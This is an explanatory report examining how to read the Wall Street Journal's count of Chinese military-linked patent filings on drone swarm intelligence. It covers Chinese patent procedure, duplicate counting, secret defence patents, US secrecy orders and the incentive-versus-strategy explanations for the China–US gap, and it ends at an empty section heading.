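# Chinese Military-Linked Patents on Animal-Inspired Drone Swarms: What the Record Behind the Wall Street Journal's January 2026 Report Shows

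## What did the Wall Street Journal report, and what is a Chinese patent filing?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is interested in drone swarms, which are groups of drones that share information and coordinate their actions with little human input. Outsiders follow research on these swarms partly through documents that Chinese institutions publish. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an article by its reporter Josh Chin that drew on such documents. CSET's *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026), a notice that shares the article's headline, gives its online publication date as 24 January. CSET is a Georgetown University research centre, and its analyst Sam Bresnick commented in the article. The newspaper ran the article on its front page on 26 January, the date used in the listing by the Hoover Institution, a research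 institute at Stanford University.

Chin worked from patent filings, procurement tenders (buyers' invitations to bid) and research papers, and concluded that the PLA is strongly interested in AI-controlled swarms of drones and robots. His leading example was a simulation at Beihang University in Beijing in which five drones modelled on hawks fought five modelled on doves. The newspaper counted at least 930 patent filings on swarm intelligence published by Chinese defence contractors, military institutes and military-linked universities since the start of 2022. Swarm intelligence means methods by which many simple units produce useful group behaviour by each following local rules, such as keeping a distance from the nearest neighbour.

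Other researchers use the same kinds of document. CSET based a report on 2,857 Chinese defence contract award notices related to AI. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. A tender is evidence that a buyer intends to spend money, while a paper describes a method and usually some test of it. A patent filing is evidence that somebody wanted exclusive rights to an idea, but the idea may exist only on a computer.

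Two American studies agree with Chin at least that the PLA is interested in drone swarms. *PLA Concepts of UAV Swarms and Manned/Unmanned Teaming*, from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, describes the PLA and its weapons developers as "keen to adopt" swarm techniques. It adds that the slightest hint of such techniques entering service attracts considerable attention in the Western media. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, covers Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024 and finds an intent to speed up work on swarms. CNA also notes that China has developed and tested uncrewed platforms since the 1960s but has largely lagged behind the leading military powers, especially in swarm research. A large number of patents and papers could therefore reflect either an intent to catch up or actual progress.

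### What makes a group of drones a swarm

In an article that Newsweek quotes, Zachary Kallenborn, an adjunct fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, defines a swarm as drones that "communicate and collaborate to accomplish shared objectives". He counted at least eleven states with announced swarm programmes, including China and the United States.

A group of drones is a swarm when the drones coordinate with one another. If one is shot down, the others detect the loss and divide its task among themselves. If ten pilots were each flying one drone at the same target and one drone were lost, the other nine would continue as before unless a pilot noticed and told the rest. Coordination among the drones can, in principle, let one operator direct a group that would otherwise need a pilot for each aircraft. The distinction is not always clear in practice, since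 drones might exchange positions to avoid collisions while people on the ground make every other decision.

### From application to grant

A patent filing is any published patent document, whether an application or a granted patent. The difference matters because China publishes applications for inventions long before deciding whether to grant a patent.

Under China's Patent Law, in the English text of the National People's Congress (2020), an applicant submits a request, a description with an abstract, and claims, which are numbered statements defining what the patent would protect. The China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), the civilian patent office, then conducts a preliminary examination. According to CNIPA's *One Picture to Understand Examination Procedures of Patent Application*, this covers the form of the documents, the fees, the time limits and any obvious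 defects of substance. If the application passes, CNIPA publishes it promptly after 18 months from the filing date, or from the date of an earlier application for the same invention if the applicant has claimed priority from it. Applicants can request earlier publication by ticking a box, without having to meet any conditions.

Publication is therefore very weak evidence of an invention's merit. An examiner assesses merit during substantive examination by comparing the invention with existing technology. The applicant has three years from the filing date to request this examination. If the applicant misses the deadline without a good excuse, CNIPA treats the application as withdrawn, though by then the document is usually public.

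CNIPA (2018) sets out the rest of the process in a flow chart. An examiner who finds a problem sends a letter of objections, called an office action. The applicant has four months to argue or amend, then two months for each later round. Members of the public can submit observations from publication until the examination ends. If the objections stand, CNIPA refuses the application. The applicant then has three months to request a re-examination and, if that fails, another three months to go to court. If the examiner finds no grounds for refusal, CNIPA grants the patent and announces it. A chart in the European Patent Office's *Patent granting procedure in China* marks this announcement as a second publication, after that of the application. One successful invention therefore leaves two documents in the databases, and anyone who counts documents instead of inventions will count it twice.

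China Daily's *China Reports Rise in Patents and Stronger IP Enforcement* (2026), which CNIPA carries on its website, gives an average review time of 15 months for invention patents, down from 20 at the end of 2020. It does not give the starting point for that count. The count more plausibly starts at substantive examination than at filing, because a 15-month average from filing would be hard to reconcile with the 18-month wait for publication unless a great many applicants ask to publish early. On that reading, an application filed on 1 March 2023 with no special requests would be published in September 2024. If examination then began immediately and took the average time, the application would become a patent in December 2025, 33 months after filing.

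That sum fits a complaint in China Trade News (2026), a Chinese business newspaper, that some applicants wait two to three years despite the official average. The newspaper attributes the delays to applicants not knowing the fast-track routes, of which it lists six. In one route, called pre-examination, a local intellectual property centre vets the application before CNIPA receives it, but only in certain technical fields. One of Beijing's two centres concentrates on fields including new information technology and high-end equipment manufacturing, so some applicants there may wait less than the average.

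The delays limit what anyone could have seen in January 2026. An application filed after late July 2024 was less than 18 months old when Chin's article appeared, so it would have been visible only if the applicant had asked for early publication. They also mean that a document published on the normal schedule in January 2022 describes work finished, or at least written up, by mid-2020.

Some patent applications are never made public. Under the Patent Law's implementing regulations, as translated in China IP Law Update's *Translation of China's Amended Implementing Regulations of the Patent Law*, a separate national defence patent agency handles any application that involves national defence and needs secrecy. CNIPA must forward any such application it receives, and it can also keep applications confidential for other national security reasons. The public record therefore contains only applications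 that nobody in the process judged to need secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell how many others exist.

### Invention patents and utility models

Everything above describes the invention patent, which can cover a product or a process. China also grants utility models, which cover only the shape or structure of a product and could cover a folding wing or a launch rack. The algorithms at the centre of swarm research, such as a method for dividing targets among drones, have no shape or structure, so they need an invention patent, which takes longer to get.

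Utility models skip both early publication and substantive examination. CNIPA grants them after the preliminary check, and the granted patent is the first document the public sees. That check has become somewhat stricter. In a submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), China reports that since 20 January 2024 its examiners also look for an obvious lack of inventiveness. Utility models are still the more common type. CNIPA granted 1.461 million of them in 2025 and 972,000 invention patents, according to Seetao's *In 2025, a total of 972000 invention patents were authorized* (2026).

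An applicant can also file for a utility model and an invention patent on the same day for the same device. The utility model is granted quickly and protects the device while an examiner reviews the invention application. The applicant then gives up the utility model when the invention patent is ready, and ends up with one patent in force and three published documents. The National People's Congress text explicitly allows this.

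### Novelty, inventiveness and practical use

The law sets three tests for a patent. One is novelty, which means that the invention is not already part of the "prior art", the technology known to the public anywhere in the world before the filing date, and that nobody filed an earlier application for the same thing. According to WIPO's *An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges*, examiners and courts compare each claim with each earlier disclosure separately and may not combine two disclosures to show that a claim lacks novelty.

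University researchers have good reason to file before they publish, because their own journal article would count as prior art against them. The law makes a few exceptions, including one for work first presented at certain academic conferences in the six months before filing. A paper on a swarm method can therefore appear well before the matching patent application is published, even though the application was filed first.

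Inventiveness is a stricter requirement, and examiners may combine earlier disclosures when assessing it. They usually find the closest prior art, identify which features distinguish the invention and what technical problem those features actually solve, and then ask whether the invention would have been obvious to a person skilled in the field. An invention patent requires "prominent substantive features" and "obvious progress" over what existed, while a utility model requires only substantive features and some progress.

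Algorithms face an extra obstacle because the law excludes "rules and methods for intellectual activities". AFD China, a law firm that has summarised CNIPA's guidelines on AI patents, notes that this exclusion covers purely abstract algorithms, so a claim needs technical features. A search procedure that imitates a wolf pack is therefore excluded unless the claim ties it to a technical use, such as planning the flight paths of several aircraft. This rule may partly explain why some of the filings mention drones, since a researcher who mainly cares about the algorithm has a legal reason to name a machine that could use it. CNIPA has since added examples on AI to its examination rules, according to China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025), but the new version took effect only on 1 January 2026, too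 late to have affected more than a small fraction of the filings the newspaper counted.

An invention meets China's practical-use requirement if someone can make or use it and it can produce positive results. The applicant doesn't need to have built a working machine. In *Gu Qingliang v. Patent Reexamination Board*, which WIPO summarises, the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, explained that the solution must obey the laws of nature, work in practice and be something industry can reproduce. The invention in Gu's application violated the law of conservation of energy, so no factory could have made it. A sensible swarm algorithm easily meets this low standard.

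The filing requirements also mean that even a granted patent on a swarm method is not evidence that a swarm has flown. CNIPA requires an invention application to include a request, claims and a description, but not a prototype or a test report. The description must be clear and complete enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention, and it must include an embodiment, which is a detailed account of one way to do so. An embodiment can be a simulation with its parameters written out. Since January 2024, the regulations have also required every application to be based on genuine inventive activity, which rules out made-up inventions but not untested ones.

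### What the background section reveals

The regulations require the description to cover, in order, the technical field, the background art, the problem, the solution and its advantages over existing technology, the drawings, and the embodiments. The background section helps readers understand the invention and helps the examiner search for earlier work, and applicants should cite earlier documents in it where possible. It is often the most useful page for working out what the inventors were trying to do. For example, it might describe the difficulty of keeping a formation together when an enemy jams its radio links, and list dependence on a single lead aircraft as a weakness of existing methods. This shows the reader which setting the inventors had in mind and which weakness concerned them, neither of which may be apparent from the claims.

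The background can also be dated reliably. An applicant may amend the documents during examination but may not go beyond what the original description and claims disclosed, and so cannot add a new purpose years later to match a new trend.

The background section is still advocacy, though restrained, since the regulations forbid promotional language. The applicant needs a gap in existing technology and so has every reason to describe one that the invention fills. The examiner can disagree about the gap, because the second step of the inventiveness test considers the problem that the distinguishing features actually solve, even if the applicant described a different one. Nobody at CNIPA has to check whether the PLA wants the invention. A paragraph about air combat is good evidence that the inventors had a military use in mind, but much weaker evidence that a military customer had asked for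 it. A background section that mentions only rescue work or crop spraying proves even less, since the same coordination method may work just as well for a combat swarm.

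## How many filings are there, and what does each count include?

The Wall Street Journal counted at least 930 Chinese military-linked filings since the start of 2022 and compared that with around 60 filings published in the United States. At least 10 of those 60 came from Chinese entities.

The two figures cover different kinds of applicant. The Chinese figure of 930 includes only applicants with military links, so it omits commercial drone makers and universities that do no defence work. The US figure of 60 appears to include all applicants, even Chinese ones. A fairer comparison would either add filings by China's civilian applicants to the 930 or limit the 60 to filings by the Pentagon's own laboratories and suppliers. Either change would widen the gap, so in this respect, at least, the newspaper did not exaggerate it.

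### What the newspaper's count leaves open

Chin does not say which database and search terms were used, how duplicates were handled, or what share of the filings CNIPA had granted. No separate account of the method seems to have appeared since.

The search terms probably matter most, because "swarm intelligence" is also the name of a family of search algorithms modelled on animals. If a shipbuilding institute used an ant-based algorithm to schedule its welding jobs, a search for "swarm intelligence" would find that filing, though it has nothing to do with drones. The same search could miss a filing on drones that bid against one another for targets, since the inventors might call the method an auction and never use the word "swarm". Without the search terms, nobody outside the newspaper can estimate how many filings the count wrongly includes or misses.

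About 49 months passed between the start of 2022 and the article's publication, so 930 filings come to about 19 a month, compared with just over one a month in the United States. The ratio is 15.5 to one. Without the 10 Chinese filings, the US total drops to about 50 and the ratio rises to 18.6 to one. Neither ratio is accurate to a decimal place. "Around 60" could mean 55 or 65, which would put the first ratio anywhere from 14 to 17, and the 930 and the 10 are both minimums because each is given as "at least."

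If the newspaper counted every applicant, some of the remaining 50 or so filings may belong to Korean, Israeli or European firms, since companies from any country can apply for a US patent. Some of the 10 or more Chinese filings in the United States may also describe inventions that are among the 930, because applicants often seek protection for one invention in several countries.

### How the CASI survey reached its totals

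The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Survey of PRC Drone Swarm Inventions* (the CASI survey), written by Maj. Emilie Stewart and released in October 2023, provides an older count with a published method. Stewart used unclassified patent records because China's defence apparatus had released no plans for swarm doctrine, strategy or research that would show how it meant to use the technology. The survey covers both applications and granted patents. The institute describes it as an exploratory study and a foundation for later analysis.

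Stewart's search for 无人机群, with a cut-off of 15 March 2023, returned 493 records. The first three characters mean "uncrewed aircraft" and the last means "group", "flock" or "swarm".

A phrase search of this kind returns irrelevant documents, such as those that mention a group of drones only in passing or describe a charging station that serves several of them. Stewart therefore applied four tests for inclusion, which cut the set by about a quarter, from 493 records to 371. If the newspaper searched by keyword and did not screen its results similarly, its count of 930 could include a comparable share of irrelevant documents.

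An exact search for Stewart's phrase would also miss filings that use only other terms, such as "multiple drones" or "bee swarm". Chinese engineers often write 无人机集群, which means much the same thing but has an extra character in the middle, so the search would miss filings that use only that form too. Her total is better read as a large sample of Chinese drone swarm filings than as a complete count.

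The 371 records covered 270 unique filings, of which 256 were still live, meaning the application was pending or the patent was in force. The PLA or defence-aligned bodies were responsible for 160, roughly three in five.

That last proportion allows a rough like-for-like version of the newspaper's comparison. If military-linked applicants also account for about three in five Chinese filings on swarm intelligence, their 930 filings would imply around 1,500 from all Chinese applicants, about 25 times the roughly 60 in the United States. This is only an illustration, because Stewart and the newspaper searched for different things and may have defined "military-linked" differently.

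### One invention, two documents

A successful invention appears in the databases twice, as a published application with a number ending in A and as a granted invention patent with a number ending in B. Utility model numbers end in U. An application and its grant normally share the digits before the letter, so an analyst can find most duplicates easily.

If duplicates stay in the count, the amount they add depends partly on when CNIPA published each document. For example, if CNIPA published an application in September 2024 and granted the patent in December 2025, both documents would fall inside the newspaper's period and add two to a raw count. If those dates were September 2021 and December 2022, only the grant would fall inside the period, adding one. An application published in late 2025 would also add only one, because the examiner would probably not have finished by January 2026.

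Removing duplicates cut Stewart's 371 records to 270 unique filings, a drop of 27%. If the 930 is a raw count of documents with the same proportion of duplicates, it represents about 680 inventions. In the extreme case, where every invention produced both an application and a grant within the period, it represents 465. If the newspaper had already removed duplicates, 930 is the number of inventions.

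Duplicates would distort the totals more than the ratio between the countries. The US patent office also normally publishes an application first and the granted patent later, so a raw count would inflate the American figure too, though perhaps not by the same proportion.

### How filings became patents in the retelling

Several outlets that repeated the story did not distinguish filings from patents. Ground News, a news aggregator, summarised the article as showing that China "leads with over 930 swarm intelligence patents since 2022". The Journal had counted filings, which include applications that CNIPA had not yet examined and others that it may since have refused.

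BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons* came closer on this point, stating that Chinese military researchers had "filed for" over 930 patents since 2022. But the newspaper's 2022 starting date is for publication, not filing. Because applications are usually published 18 months after filing, many of the documents published in 2022 were filed in 2020 or early 2021. BGR also compared the total with "only 60 by U.S. engineers", which is wrong because, according to the newspaper, Chinese entities filed at least 10 of the 60.

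Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks* gives a third version, describing the Beihang patent as "one of hundreds of patents issued in recent years" to Chinese defence companies and military-related universities for advances in swarm intelligence. That may well be true, since 930 filings over four years could easily include several hundred grants. But the total isn't evidence of how many were granted, and checking would require sorting the documents by type and counting the grants.

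### Why 160 and 930 do not give a growth rate

The two military-linked totals are 160 filings by March 2023 and 930 by January 2026. The counts differ in too many ways to show that filings rose nearly sixfold in under three years.

| | Wall Street Journal | CASI survey |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Swarm intelligence | Drone swarms |
| Search terms | Unknown | 无人机群 |
| Period | Publications since the start of 2022 | Records up to 15 March 2023 |
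| Applicants | Military-linked only | All, with military-linked ones identified |
| Duplicates | Unknown | Removed |
| Military-linked total | At least 930 | 160 |

The periods overlap by more than 14 months, so a PLA university's application that CNIPA published in June 2022, for example, could be in both totals. The 930 figure is therefore not an update of Stewart's count, and adding the two could count some applications twice.

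The overlap also allows a rough comparison of the two searches. If the newspaper's filings had appeared at an even pace, about 275 would have come out between January 2022 and the middle of March 2023. That is well above the 160 that Stewart attributed to the PLA and defence-aligned bodies for the whole period up to her cut-off. The newspaper's search may have been much broader, or may have counted documents instead of inventions. Most of its filings may also have appeared after March 2023, which would be real growth. Both explanations could be true, and the published totals are not enough to separate them.

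Even a consistent count of documents could be misleading, because CNIPA's examiners have worked faster since 2020. Grants are published sooner as a result, so more documents would have appeared in those years even if inventors had come up with no more ideas than before.

Calculating a usable growth rate would require a single search with one set of rules, sorted by filing year. Stewart's method is clear enough to repeat with a later cut-off, but filings from the most recent 18 months would always be undercounted because applications can take that long to be published. In her own search, applications filed after mid-September 2021 could appear only if the applicant had requested early publication or chosen a utility model.

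### China's secret patents

Neither count includes patents that China keeps secret. A separate agency handles defence applications under its own regulations. An undated draft revision of those regulations, *国防专利条例（修订草案）*, defines a national defence patent as an invention patent that needs secrecy and either concerns defence interests or could be useful in building up national defence. Under the draft, the defence patent agency examines each application, and if it approves, CNIPA formally grants the patent for 20 years from the filing date. The State Council's department for the defence industry oversees civilian applicants, and the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, oversees military ones.

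Under the draft, inventors may not apply for even a defence patent if the state has classified the invention as top secret. An invention with military uses could therefore end up in the public databases, in the secret patent system or in neither. Counts like Stewart's and the newspaper's include only inventions in the public databases. A general method for keeping drones in formation could plausibly be public, while a version tuned to a particular aircraft's radar and weapons would more likely be secret.

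*Special Requirement for National Defense Patents from the Perspective of Examination* (Wang, 2024) discusses cases in which an applicant has sought both a secret defence patent and an ordinary public patent for the same invention. Wang works at the National Defence Patent Examination Centre in Beijing, where examiners check for secrecy when an application arrives, during the preliminary and substantive examinations, and at any re-examination. They treat the double application as a defect, but Wang finds it unclear which legal provision they should cite against it. Some ordinary filings by defence institutes may therefore have a secret counterpart, which readers could not tell from the public document.

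Figures on the size of the secret system are scarce and old. World Defense Review's *annual increase of chinese defense* (2012), a blog post, puts the average growth in defence patent applications at 34.9% a year over the preceding decade, which compounds to about a twentyfold increase. According to the post, applicants filed more in 2011 alone than in the 20 years before 2005, and the share of defence patents involving information technology rose from 38% in 2002 to 55% in 2011. The post gives no totals, so the growth could have started from a few dozen applications or several thousand. It is also far too old to indicate how many secret filings on swarms exist now.

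### Secrecy orders in the United States

The United States has no separate patent system for defence inventions, but it can keep ordinary applications secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), patent office staff compare each new application with a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to the relevant government agency. If the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office imposes a secrecy order. The order binds the inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention, and in peacetime the government must renew it every year.

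While an order is in force, the patent office does not publish the application or grant a patent, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. A swarm invention under such an order would be missing from the newspaper's count of 60.

The list of sensitive subjects is classified. The most recent publicly available version, from 1971, includes inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons, so the initial screening was broad, at least then. Most secrecy orders cover inventions by the government or by companies working under government contracts. These groups are also the most likely to be developing military swarms, so the public US count probably misses a larger share of military work than of civilian work.

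Unlike China, the United States releases totals for its invention secrecy orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the patent office's figures of 5,915 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2020 and 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024. In *Your patent sucks*, a video from February 2026, patent attorney Steve Hansen gives a newer total of 6,543 and counts 18 orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

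New orders have risen much faster than the total. Agencies requested 87 in fiscal 2022, 125 in 2023 and 356 in 2024. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356, or almost four in five. Some of these inventions were unclassified. In the breakdown that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, 145 of the 2024 orders come under export control and 94 under the main category for classified inventions. The figures are not divided by technology, so they don't show whether drones contributed to the 2024 increase.

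The number of secrecy orders puts a rough ceiling on how much of the gap they could explain. U.S. agencies imposed 568 new orders in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, covering every kind of technology. Even if all 568 concerned drone swarms, which is implausible, adding them to the 60 public American filings would give 628, still about 300 short of China's 930. Fiscal 2025 raised the number of orders in effect by only 72. A more realistic assumption, that one new order in twenty concerned swarms, would add 28 American filings and lower the ratio from 15.5 to about 10.5. That would be a substantial correction, but it leaves out any filings kept secret under China's own system.

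## Why are there so many more filings in China than in the United States?

Chin's article gives two explanations for the gap between at least 930 military-linked Chinese filings and about 60 American ones. The first is that patents count towards the evaluation of Chinese university science departments, so researchers have a reason to file even when nobody wants the invention. The second is strategic and comes from Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She says that swarms suit a country that makes most of the world's small drones, while the United States favours capable single drones that work with people.

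If incentives cause the gap, China should lead by a similar margin in most fields, because a department presumably gets much the same credit for a patent on a battery as for one on a drone swarm. If strategy causes it, the margin should be unusually wide for swarms.

### The gap across all technologies

Chinese applicants filed 1.9 million patent applications in 2025, 3.9 times the 489,766 filed by American applicants, according to the WIPO data in Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's American figure counts filings by place of publication and includes some from Chinese applicants, so comparing the two countries' patent offices may match it more closely. WIPO's *Patents highlights* lists 603,194 applications at the US office in 2024 and nearly two million at China's (CNIPA), a ratio of 3.3 to one or slightly less. WIPO reports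 utility models separately, so they do not inflate these figures.

The ratio of Chinese to American filings is 15.5 for swarm intelligence, about four times the ratio of 3.9 for all technologies. If swarm filings had followed the general pattern, there would have been about 230 Chinese filings to the 60 American ones. China's greater volume of patenting in general therefore accounts for a factor of about four, and another factor of about four remains for swarm intelligence. That remaining factor would be above six using the rough estimate of 1,500 swarm filings from all Chinese applicants, including civilian ones.

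Incentives explain only part of China's overall lead in patent filings. China has about four times as many people as the United States, and the two countries file at nearly the same rate per person. Some Chinese applications exist only because someone wanted credit for them, but a country of that size would file many anyway.

The leftover factor can't all be attributed to strategy, either. WIPO's totals cover every kind of applicant, while the 930 filings come only from military-linked ones. If the ratio of Chinese to American filings is higher among universities than among companies, incentives explain some of the leftover factor too. The ratio may also vary by field, so China's lead in computer technology, the largest field in 2024 with 13% of published applications worldwide, could be wider or narrower than its overall lead. Comparing only university filings in computing would be much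 better than using the national totals.

### Rewards for filing

In 2020, China's education ministry, science ministry and CNIPA admitted in joint opinions on university patents that Chinese universities, compared with leading ones abroad, still have the problem of "emphasizing quantity over quality", according to CSET's English translation, *Certain Opinions of the Ministry of Education*. The agencies told universities to stop counting patents in recruitment, performance appraisals, grants, scholarships and professional titles, and to give more weight to technology transfer, according to China's State Council. Universities also had to stop paying researchers for filing applications and to phase out payments for granted patents.

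Companies and individuals outside universities were also rewarded for patents. According to a 2021 commentary in China Daily, the rewards included tax cuts for companies, professional titles for individuals, extra points in university admissions and shorter sentences for prisoners. The commentary also said that some companies colluded with patent firms and government staff to fraudulently obtain tax cuts and subsidies.

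Local governments also paid subsidies. In January 2021 CNIPA ordered them to end subsidies for filing by 30 June 2021 and those for granted patents by 2025, according to China IP Law Update (2021). In the order, which CSET translated as *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration* (2021), CNIPA wrote that some of them still "blindly pursue quantitative indicators". A year later it told local governments to cut the remaining aid by at least 25 percentage points a year, according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022).

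Applications are normally published 18 months after filing, so one filed on the last day of the filing subsidies would have appeared at the end of December 2022. Most applications published in the first year of the newspaper's four-year period were therefore filed while local governments could still pay for filing. Most of those published later were not, although their applicants could still hope for a subsidy if CNIPA granted the patent. Filing subsidies could have directly increased the number of early applications among the 930, but they do not explain the later ones well.

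The order did not end the practice entirely. In January 2026, CNIPA's deputy director, Rui Wenbiao, was still describing efforts to eliminate local subsidies completely, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026). Rui also cited a document from nine government departments requiring that patent numbers "should not be directly used as the main criteria" for evaluating staff, projects and universities. This is weaker than the 2020 rule because it allows patent numbers as a secondary criterion. It also suggests that some institutions had kept using patent counts in evaluations. Chin's description of departments judged partly on patents is consistent with both points.

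The central government still has its own patent target. It used to track invention patents per 10,000 people and now tracks "high-value" ones, of which China had 16 per 10,000 people at the end of 2025. The goal for 2030 is at least 22, according to China Daily's *Patent push aimed at improving innovation* (2026). More than 70% of high-value patents are in what the government calls strategic emerging industries, which include next-generation information technology. A patent on drone coordination might well qualify as high-value. If so, the reform has weakened the incentive to patent just anything but kept an incentive to patent drone coordination.

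### How many university patents anyone uses

If universities file for credit, many of their patents should go unused. CNIPA measures this with the industrialisation rate, roughly the share of invention patents put into production. China IP News' *A Data Snapshot of China's Special Action Plan for Patent Commercialization* (2026) gives a rate of 10.1% for universities and 17.2% for research institutes at the end of 2025. The rate for companies is much higher. Xinhua's *China vigorously pursues transformation, industrialization of patents* (2025) reports 53.3% for 2024, and GMT8 Press' *"China Patent Survey Report 2025" released* (2026) reports 54.0% from CNIPA's 2025 survey.

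The university rate was 3.9% in 2022, according to Xinhua's *China Completes Patent Screening at Universities, Research Institutions to Enhance Commercialization* (2026), and has risen quickly since. The rise followed a three-year government campaign in which CNIPA and its partners reviewed 1.349 million patents at more than 2,700 universities and research institutions. They judged that about half, or 680,000, had strong commercial potential. About 80,000 reached the market during the campaign.

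These numbers support the incentive explanation, but less firmly than they seem to. Hu Wenhui, a deputy head of CNIPA, blamed the low rate on researchers with little commercial vision, slow and risky transfers, and a shortage of specialists who can arrange them. Any of these can keep a good invention from being used. CNIPA's figures also don't include a rate for American universities under the same definition, so they can't show that the low rate is peculiar to China.

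A defence institute could adopt a university's method for dividing targets among drones in a swarm without anyone selling a product, and CNIPA might not record this as industrialisation. The 10.1% figure is a reason to doubt that most university filings on swarms lead to hardware, but it is not an estimate of how many the PLA uses.

### Unexamined patents and abnormal applications

Utility models explain very little of the gap. CNIPA grants them without substantive examination, and a common complaint is that Chinese patent statistics are full of them. But Stewart found that only about 5% of the records in the CASI survey were utility models. Nationally, CNIPA granted three utility models for every two invention patents in 2025, even after utility model grants fell by 27% that year. If about 5% of the newspaper's Chinese filings are also utility models, removing them reduces the count from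 930 to about 884 and the ratio of Chinese to U.S. filings from 15.5 to 14.7.

However, Stewart's 5% is low mostly because of the subject, since algorithms do not qualify for utility models, so it is not a sign of unusually good inventions. Even if few of the 930 are utility models, a large number could still be applications that no examiner has assessed.

CNIPA also pursues applications it calls "abnormal," such as several for what is obviously the same invention. It investigated 597,000 in 2024, according to National Law Review, down from 815,000 in 2021. The 2024 figure was about 10% of that year's applications, if the total includes utility models and designs. If 10% of the swarm filings are also abnormal, removing them and the utility models would leave about 795 Chinese filings, or 13 for each American one.

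Bringing the swarm ratio down to the 3.9 for all technologies would mean removing about three in four of the Chinese filings and none of the 60 American ones. Even that comparison overstates how much low-quality filings could explain, because the 3.9 still includes China's abnormal applications in other fields. Outright abuse therefore can't account for much of the gap between the two ratios. Milder padding might account for more. A researcher who adjusts a known search algorithm, simulates it with a few drones and files the result has broken no rule, and CNIPA would not count the application as abnormal.

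### Small drones in large numbers

Pettyjohn argues that an attacker can send cheap drones against a defended target and accept losing most of them if factories can replace them. With software that lets the drones coordinate, a shortage of pilots doesn't limit the size of the attack, so the software is most valuable to whoever can build the most drones. Similarly, Hosford (2026) argues in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* that adding AI to swarm-capable systems could let the PLA deploy more drones without more people, or perhaps with fewer.

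China certainly has the factories to make drones. Industry estimates commonly put Shenzhen-based DJI's share of the world commercial drone market at 70% or more. Hosford adds that China is far ahead of other countries in making batteries, which largely determine how far a small drone can fly and how much it can carry. Some suppliers already sell products with little obvious civilian use. One small company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, advertises a vision module that fits a 10-inch quadcopter and recognizes targets autonomously.

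Market share is only a rough guide to military capacity, though. DJI's share measures sales of civilian drones, many of which carry cameras and depend on radio links that an enemy could jam. A factory could switch to military models, but it would need warheads, different radios and probably different navigation equipment. Hosford also warns that civilian and military goods are mixed at Chinese trade exhibitions and hard to separate.

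The argument is weaker where it links factories to patents. A university group can invent and simulate a swarm algorithm without a single drone, so manufacturing capacity does not make such work easier to file. Capacity could still matter indirectly, because if the PLA expects to have huge numbers of small drones, it has a reason to fund research into controlling them, and some of that research will end up in patent filings. This is plausible, but the evidence would have to come from funding records or PLA writings, since the number of filings would be the same if the researchers had chosen the topic themselves.

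PLA writings give Pettyjohn's view some support beyond the intent to speed up swarm research that CNA found. In a study of PLA concepts quoted by FlightGlobal, the China Aerospace Studies Institute judged Chinese thinking on swarms more mature than thinking on crewed-uncrewed teaming, in which drones work with piloted aircraft, and "more likely to be deployed in a near-term conflict". But it also found that the PLA sees high value in both, so China differs from the United States in emphasis and has not chosen swarms over teaming.

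### What the United States builds instead

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is the clearest American example of what Pettyjohn describes. It pairs uncrewed jets with piloted fighters, and its first two designs, from General Atomics and Anduril, began flying in 2025. The jets are far larger and more expensive than the quadcopters in a typical swarm, and a nearby pilot can direct them.

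The United States has worked on swarms for years, so its small number of recent patent filings is not evidence that American engineers cannot build one. In October 2016 three Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and the Pentagon reported that the drones made decisions collectively and flew in formation. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then ran a programme called OFFSET, which aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. The programme held its last field experiment in 2021.

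The newspaper's count may also include the Chinese surge in filings but miss an earlier American one, because it begins in 2022 and China started from behind. Inventors on Perdix or in the early years of OFFSET would have filed most of their applications by 2020, and the US office would normally have published those before 2022. A search from 2010 onwards would show whether there was an earlier American surge.

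More recently the Pentagon has moved towards the cheap, numerous drones that Pettyjohn associates with China. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years to counter China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon also hired companies to write software to coordinate them. In 2025 it began a programme called Drone Dominance, which plans to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones. One person can fly such a drone alone, so a large order does not amount to a swarm programme. But the planned purchases do weaken the idea that the United States simply prefers a few capable aircraft. Some patent applications from this newer work may also not be public yet.

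American vocabulary could also lower the US count. Engineers on these programmes often use the terms "collaborative autonomy" or "teaming", so a US application on several drones that share targets with a pilot may never use the phrase "swarm intelligence". Secrecy could lower the count too. If one in twenty new US secrecy orders concerns swarms, the ratio of Chinese to US filings falls to about 10.5, and the factor that the all-technology comparison leaves unexplained falls from four to 2.7.

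Strategy can therefore explain at most part of the leftover factor, because wording, timing, secrecy and any extra pressure to file that is particular to Chinese universities also contribute to it. Incentives may explain much of the general factor and some of the leftover, but nobody has measured either share. The strategic explanation is still worth testing because, unlike incentives, it implies that China's lead should be much smaller in filings on crewed-uncrewed teaming, where American programmes are strongest. If an analyst ran the same search for teaming and again found a ratio of about 15, the likelier cause would be the way Chinese defence researchers use the patent system.

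## Which institutions file, and how are they tied to the PLA?

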